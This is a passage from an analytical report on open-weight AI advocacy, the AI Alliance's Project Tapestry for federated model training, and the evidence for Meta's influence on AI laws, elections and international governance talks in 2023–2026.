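An international body that counted chips or inspected closed laboratories would not conflict with any of these positions. Licensing is harder to reconcile with them, because a regulator that can refuse a licence can stop a company from publishing its weights. Whether the coalitions would call that a premature or blanket restriction probably depends on how many models would need a licence.

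The 2026 signatories were also divided over a slowdown. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had signed by early August, and in September Altman, Hassabis and Musk welcomed Amodei's proposal to slow down. Zuckerberg therefore cannot count on everyone who defends open weights to oppose coordination.

### Who joined and why

Chip makers have the simplest motive. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips. Open models can create that demand in any company or country with somewhere to run them. An inspectorate that tracked chips would also add to the industry's paperwork.

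Axios argued that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. This fits Nvidia and Anthropic but fits Google and OpenAI less well, since they sell closed models but still signed the letter. They gave up little by signing, because the letter contained no request for anyone to publish a model.

Smaller developers want models they could not afford to train. Hugging Face and the French company Mistral have backed several of these efforts. In March 2026, Mistral also joined Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, in which eight AI companies are building open models on Nvidia's computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together*. The coalition gives smaller developers an alternative to Meta's models but makes them more dependent on Nvidia.

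Academics need a model's weights to study how it works and where it fails. Some who signed the Mozilla statement, such as Deborah Raji of Berkeley, are known for exposing the flaws of commercial AI, so they had little reason to help Meta avoid scrutiny.

Free-market groups object more to regulation itself. In *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), published by the R Street Institute, they complained that a Californian bill regulated the development of models. LeCun made the same objection to controls on research. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology think tank, urged the United States to defend open models internationally as part of its support for the free flow of data. That position directly opposes international limits on open models, but it does not rule out other kinds of inspection.

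Governments mostly want to depend less on foreign suppliers. The digital ministers of France and Taiwan signed the Mozilla statement. At the UN in June 2026, delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica supported LeCun's case for open AI, as Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*. Alberto Gago also supported it, saying technological destiny should not be up to "a few techno bros". Gago runs Spain's AI supervision agency, so he evidently sees no conflict between open models and regulation.

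### How Project Tapestry works

LeCun's plan for a shared global model goes back to his time at Meta. In June 2026 he told the UN audience that he had promoted the idea for almost three years and had tried to persuade Meta's leadership to play an important role, "but that didn't quite fly", according to Belshaw's transcript. He did not say why, but one possible reason is that Meta decided what went into each new Llama model and would have had to share that decision under his plan.

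After leaving Meta, he and colleagues at the AI Alliance started Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance announced in April 2026. About 30 people met in Paris in May to plan it. The process they outlined, described in AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, has six steps:

1. Each partner receives a copy of a shared base model.
2. The partner trains its copy on its own data, using computers it controls.
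3. It sends back the changes in the model's weights and keeps the data.
4. Reviewers check the changes and merge those they accept into the base model. They keep a history so that they can undo a bad update.
5. Partners receive the improved model, and the cycle repeats.
6. Any partner can adapt the model to its own language, laws or industry, and owns the result.

Suppose one weight in the base model is 0.50. Training in India raises it to 0.56, and training in Australia raises it to 0.52. A simple average of the two changes gives:

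0.50 + (0.06 + 0.02) ÷ 2 = 0.54

If India trained on three times as much data, and the merge took that into account, the result would be:

0.50 + (3 × 0.06 + 1 × 0.02) ÷ 4 = 0.55

The second method gives a result closer to what India's training alone produced. Real merges involve billions of weights and may use more complicated rules, but whoever chooses the method still has to decide how much influence the best-equipped partners should have.

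Keeping data local does not guarantee privacy, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and output them later. In AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*, Dean Wampler, who helps lead the technical work, called this one of the hard problems.

### What Tapestry has produced

The first results came on 1 September 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models without moving any training data, according to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*. When one site lost its connection, the others kept training on the latest update they had.

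Other findings were less encouraging. Halving the number of merges while holding total training constant made the result about a third worse, but frequent merging is slow for a large model. Sending the weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model at one gigabit a second would take 1.8 hours, though compression could shorten this. Unequal hardware was also a problem. The Indian site had more computing power and finished its data first, so it merged only a couple of updates from the Australian one.

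The most awkward result concerns LeCun's argument that open models protect cultural diversity. Training a model on culturally grounded data changed how it answered surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. A model might give a country's typical answers to a questionnaire and still behave much as it did before the training. The Alliance reported this openly and made it a subject of the next round of work, planned for September to November.

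Tapestry is still far from the frontier. The Alliance planned to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier-scale one no earlier than summer 2027, if it could find the money, data and computing power. Its 2026 campaign sought 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing, equivalent to 10,000 AI chips running for a year. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 can manage in training, the total would be:

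10,000 × 3.15 × 10⁷ × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ calculations

That is more than three times what the largest Llama 3.1 model took, but only about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model. It is also a target for all the Alliance's work, so Tapestry would get only part of it.

### Tapestry and an inspectorate

| | Project Tapestry | An IAEA-style body for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Build a strong model and share it | Check that developers keep to agreed limits |
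| Membership | Companies, universities and public bodies that choose to contribute | States, which would give inspectors access to companies |
| Powers | Accept or reject changes to the shared model | Examine sites, chips and training records |
| Enforcement | Undo a bad update; no control over partners' own versions | Report violations to governments, which decide on penalties |

A country could sensibly join both Tapestry and an inspectorate, since neither would replace the other. Tapestry could give countries an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers of AI models, and an inspectorate could tell them what OpenAI or Z.ai was training.

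The IAEA both helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and inspects them. Under its statute, it can suspend that help if a country breaks the rules. Tapestry's designers want to make such a withdrawal impossible. Christopher Nguyen, its chief architect, told the Paris workshop that partners should not have things "yanked" from them because somebody changed strategy. Permanent access would protect a small country whose supplier decides to close its models, but it would equally protect a partner that retrains its version to attack computer networks.

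Tapestry could also make inspection harder. The Alliance says that "no single authority" controls a training run, so a regulator would have to decide who needed the licence and whether to count the computing at all sites together. But an inspector could learn a lot from the project's record of who contributed each update.

### Disagreements among the members

The AI Alliance started without agreeing on what "open" meant. At the launch, IBM's Sriram Raghavan said a working group would explore different levels of openness, as Lazzaro (2023) reported in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*. Lazzaro also cited researchers who had called Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". In its March 2025 advice to Washington, the Alliance still thought it premature to adopt a formal definition of open-source AI.

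Supporters of open models also differ over the future of closed ones. According to Fortune, Huang wrote in July 2026 that the world needed both open and closed models at the frontier. LeCun expects open platforms to displace proprietary ones, as free software did on internet servers in the early 2000s.

The sharpest conflict is over whose independence open models should serve. The 2026 letter promised American leadership, and the Alliance had asked Washington to secure American influence over the bodies that set international standards. A year after that request, the Alliance was offering other countries a way to rely less on American companies. The attendance list for Tapestry's Paris workshop included nobody from Meta, but it did include Rick Stevens of Argonne, a US government laboratory, and Jie Tang of GLM, the Chinese model family that American officials would soon be testing as a security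 risk.

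## Meta's influence on laws and international talks

A government can agree with Meta without having been persuaded by it. Good evidence of influence would have three parts:

1. Meta acted before the decision, for example by lobbying, giving evidence or spending money.
2. The decision-makers cited its argument or adopted its proposal.
3. The result differed from what they already wanted.

If all three hold, Meta demonstrably influenced the result. If Meta acted and its argument appears in the result, but others were making the same argument or the decision-makers already leaned that way, Meta's influence is plausible. Otherwise, Meta and the decision-makers merely agreed.

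This test probably misses some influence, because agenda-setting (shaping which problems politicians think about) leaves few traces in a speech or a veto message. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how the industry affects regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy.

| Case | Level | Did Meta act first? | Was its argument used? | Did it change the result? | Grade |
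|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's Security Council briefing, 2024 | International | Yes | No | No | Mere agreement |
| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | State | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Plausible influence |
| EU rules on open models, 2023–2025 | EU | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Plausible influence, on the exemption only |
| Election spending, 2025–2026 | State | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Plausible influence |
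| US rejection of global AI governance, 2025 | International | Yes, on related issues | No clear sign | Probably not | Mere agreement |

### LeCun at the Security Council

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, briefed the Security Council on 19 December 2024 at a meeting the United States had convened. According to the verbatim record, UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), he said that foundation models, the general-purpose models that others adapt, must be free and open source. He also wanted developers to train them together in data centres around the world. He praised Meta's part in this, saying that people had downloaded Llama 650 million times and published 85,000 models derived from it.

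He saw no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He asked governments to cooperate in providing cultural material and supercomputers for a shared open model, and in unifying their regulations so that these did not hinder open models.

All 15 Council members spoke after him. Many thanked him, but none took up either proposal. South Korea's delegate warned that AI could escape human control. Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, wanted the Council to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". Ecuador's foreign minister did not want rivalry between states to block a future international regulator for AI hardware, which is fairly close to an inspectorate for chips.

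A few remarks overlapped with LeCun's. France warned against fragmented rules, and Russia wanted AI to respect each civilisation's history and traditions. But Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence*, a preview of the meeting, shows that the United States had already asked in its concept note how to avoid "a patchwork of global governance". Governments had also endorsed open AI models as a public good in the UN's Global Digital Compact, three months before the meeting.

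The briefing also cannot be the reason the UN has no equivalent of the IAEA for AI. The Secretary-General's advisory body on AI had declined to recommend one in its final report that September, although it said governments might need an institution with verification and enforcement powers if the risks grew. The body's members included executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but nobody from Meta.

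LeCun may have had some effect later. Sierra Leone's delegate called the 2024 briefings "thought-provoking", and in June 2026 a delegate from the country supported his case for open AI at the UN. However, Sierra Leone had asked in 2024 for a global AI fund and technology transfer, so it already had its own reasons to want models it did not have to build.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable if models they directly controlled caused harm. Developers would also have needed a way to turn those models off.

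Meta opposed the bill openly. Sherman wrote to Wiener that it would endanger the open models that small businesses relied on, and LeCun attacked the bill on social media. Meta and many independent developers objected that nobody can switch off a downloaded model. Wiener answered this objection by amending the bill so that the shutdown requirement did not cover copies outside a developer's control.

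The other opponents had different reasons. OpenAI wanted the federal government to handle the issue, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was worried about start-ups. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who later briefed the Security Council alongside LeCun, feared the bill would harm academic research and open models. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, argued that it would "kill California tech," KQED reported. The California Chamber of Commerce lobbied against AI regulation alongside the technology companies.

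Twelve days before vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom said at a technology conference that he was worried the bill could have a chilling effect on the open-source community. But his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mentioned neither Meta nor open models. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

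The second complaint resembles LeCun's view that governments should regulate products, not research. The first is much less convenient for Meta, because a law based on it could cover many more open models. Newsom also rejected the idea that California should leave the matter to the federal government, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom had warned against overregulating AI in May, before Sherman's letter, so he may well have vetoed the bill anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a veto was 60 percent without Meta's opposition and 66 percent with it. Given that he did veto the bill, the chance that Meta made the difference would be:

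(0.66 − 0.60) ÷ 0.66 ≈ 9 percent

Even if Meta lobbied fairly effectively, it was probably not the reason for the veto. Its influence is plausible because Newsom clearly heard the open-source argument, but no public evidence shows that he heard it from Meta or changed his mind because of it.

### The EU's rules on open models

Meta had plenty of access in Brussels. In 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that Meta spent €10 million a year lobbying EU institutions, more than any other company, although this covered all issues, not only AI. In *Byte by Byte* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory found that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year, and industry took part in 84 of them. The count shows how much access companies had, but not whose arguments succeeded.

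The AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts developers of open models from some documentation requirements. Meta wanted lighter rules for open models, but so did others. In July 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and several nonprofit developers asked for requirements that small open projects could meet. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models. The French and German governments wanted to protect their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had lobbied hard.

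The exemption also fits Meta's models poorly. It excludes models that pose systemic risk, and the largest Llama 3.1 model was trained with nearly four times the computing power at which the law presumes such risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, smaller Llama models do not qualify either, because a licence that restricts companies above a certain number of users, as Meta's does, is not open source. If Meta had written the exemption, it would presumably have made sure its own models qualified.

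Meta may have had some influence by adding to the general pressure for an exemption, but its refusal to sign the EU's code of practice had none. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law.

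OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed anyway, while Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission kept the code, and the legal requirements took effect on 2 August. They also apply to Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

### What Meta spent on elections

Meta put $65 million into the 2026 elections, its largest political investment so far, then took back $25 million. Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, gave the figures, citing the New York Times:

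| Group | Received from Meta | Refunded | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | $45 million | $22 million | $23 million |
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | $20 million | $3 million | $17 million |
| Total | $65 million | $25 million | $40 million |

A company spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them.

Meta also has two smaller groups. Between January and March 2026, the first received $2.75 million and spent $1.36 million, according to tax filings in ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project*. The second received the same amount and spent $694,332, according to ProPublica's *Making Our Tomorrow*. The $65 million reportedly covers all four groups, so the smaller two probably got their money through the larger ones, and adding that money to the $65 million would count it twice.

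Meta said the national group would help state lawmakers who supported the industry amid a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations," according to Quartz. It said it was worried that California's rules could "block AI progress" when explaining the Californian group, according to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*.

Besides AI, Meta lists children's safety, privacy and competition among the issues on which it lobbies. Bowden (2025) reported in *Meta Launches Super PAC to Influence AI Regulation* that the national group also wanted parents to control how their children used AI apps.

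Google, Meta and other technology interests provided at least 20 percent of the money given to outside groups in California's legislative races, according to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026). Some of them also wanted to protect their data centres, and cryptocurrency firms were opposing regulation of their own industry. CalMatters found that Meta spent nearly $30 million on Californian politics in 2025, including the $20 million for its committee and at least $4.6 million for lobbying state officials, far more than in any earlier year.

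Wolffe (2026) reported in *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* that Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on the legislative races and helped elect nine business-backed Democrats. Political analysts told KQED that industry-funded groups won mostly by backing Democrats in safe districts (*Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*). Those wins make the groups' record look more impressive than it is. But California sends the top two primary candidates to the general election regardless of party, so two Democrats can face each other in a safe Democratic seat, and money may help decide which kind of Democrat wins.

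The winners had not taken their seats by early December 2026, so it is not yet known how they will vote on AI. Meta's influence on state policy is plausible but not yet demonstrated.

Meta's election money also differs from the larger sums spent on Congress. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and several individuals as donors. The centre, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, argues that companies tend to get the policies they pay for.

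The congressional results were weaker. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by either of two rival networks in the closest races lost. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, as public anger over data centres and jobs grew.

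All four of Meta's groups support candidates for state office. State legislators can pass safety laws, but they do not negotiate or vote on treaties, so this spending could not directly affect an IAEA for AI.

### The American rejection of global governance

On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Nine months earlier, Blinken had asked the Council to help enforce international norms. LeCun also spoke at that meeting, but the obvious reason for the reversal is that Donald Trump had since replaced Joe Biden as president.

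Trump's opposition to international bodies went beyond AI. He ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement on his first day back in office. His party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris against excessive regulation, and the United States declined to sign the summit's statement. Kratsios defended national sovereignty and dismissed "so-called existential risk", whereas Zuckerberg mainly argues that a few people or companies could gain too much power.

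Vance used one argument that sounds like Meta's. He told the Paris summit that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. LeCun had made the same charge in October 2023, but the investor Marc Andreessen had made it earlier, in a June 2023 essay that compared AI companies to bootleggers. Andreessen later supported Trump's campaign, and Vance could easily have picked up the argument from him or from others in Silicon Valley.

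Meta tried to win the administration's goodwill. Anastasakos reported that it gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and $5 million towards his White House ballroom. Like Nvidia and many investors, Meta also urged Washington to support open models, and the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged such models. Meta may have had some influence on that domestic policy. Kratsios also has a personal connection to Meta through Wang, who now runs its AI work and was his boss at Scale AI, but Kratsios left Scale before Meta invested in it and hired Wang.

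None of this shows that Meta changed Washington's position on global governance, and Washington may have influenced Meta instead. In 2023 Clegg wanted an international agency in case AI became autonomous, but by August 2026 Zuckerberg was presenting AI policy as a matter of American leadership, after more than a year of similar statements from the White House.

In September 2026 Zuckerberg and other technology leaders signed Trump's "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a voluntary pact for companies to police themselves. The pact is close to what Zuckerberg had advocated that month when he rejected a coordinated slowdown. But it is weak evidence of Meta's influence, because it also suits Trump, who prefers lawsuits to new rules, and rival companies signed it too.

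### Laws that passed anyway

California's passage of SB 53 shows that Meta cannot always stop regulation. Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047 and six days after the launch of Meta's national election group. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. After the veto, Newsom had asked Li and other experts to advise him, and their work helped shape SB 53.

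SB 53 is milder than SB 1047 because it does not require developers to be able to shut models down. Meta called SB 53 a positive step. Opponents of SB 1047, including Meta, may therefore have helped to weaken regulation without preventing it.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After months of industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul had that ban removed before signing the law in December. The AI Alliance, which Meta co-founded, had advertised against the bill. The final version still requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours.

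Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, later ran for Congress. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is hard to read as a vote against regulation. Meta's four groups were not involved in the race.

Illinois went further than either state. One of Meta's smaller groups put $750,000 into its Illinois committee in February 2026 and had spent $561,032 by 9 March, shortly before the state's primary, according to Follow the Money IL's *Making Our Tomorrow*. In July the governor signed a law that will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported. Meta's spending evidently did not deter the legislators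 who passed the law, though the candidates elected in November had no vote on it.

The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to support a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

None of the three state laws requires a license, so a developer can release a model without the state's permission. Meta has been most consistent in opposing licensing, but the laws may omit it for other reasons. Google and OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, and many legislators doubted that a state could judge individual models.

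### The US–China talks

The United States also began discussing AI with China in 2026, despite its speech at the UN. After a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November and said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

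These talks are consistent with Kratsios's speech, because he rejected control by international bodies and the two governments are dealing with each other directly. They also reveal little about Meta's power. Zuckerberg has opposed a coordinated slowdown, but an incident channel would not slow anyone down. Trump gave no details of the guardrails, so Meta has not yet had to decide whether to lobby against an international agreement with inspections.
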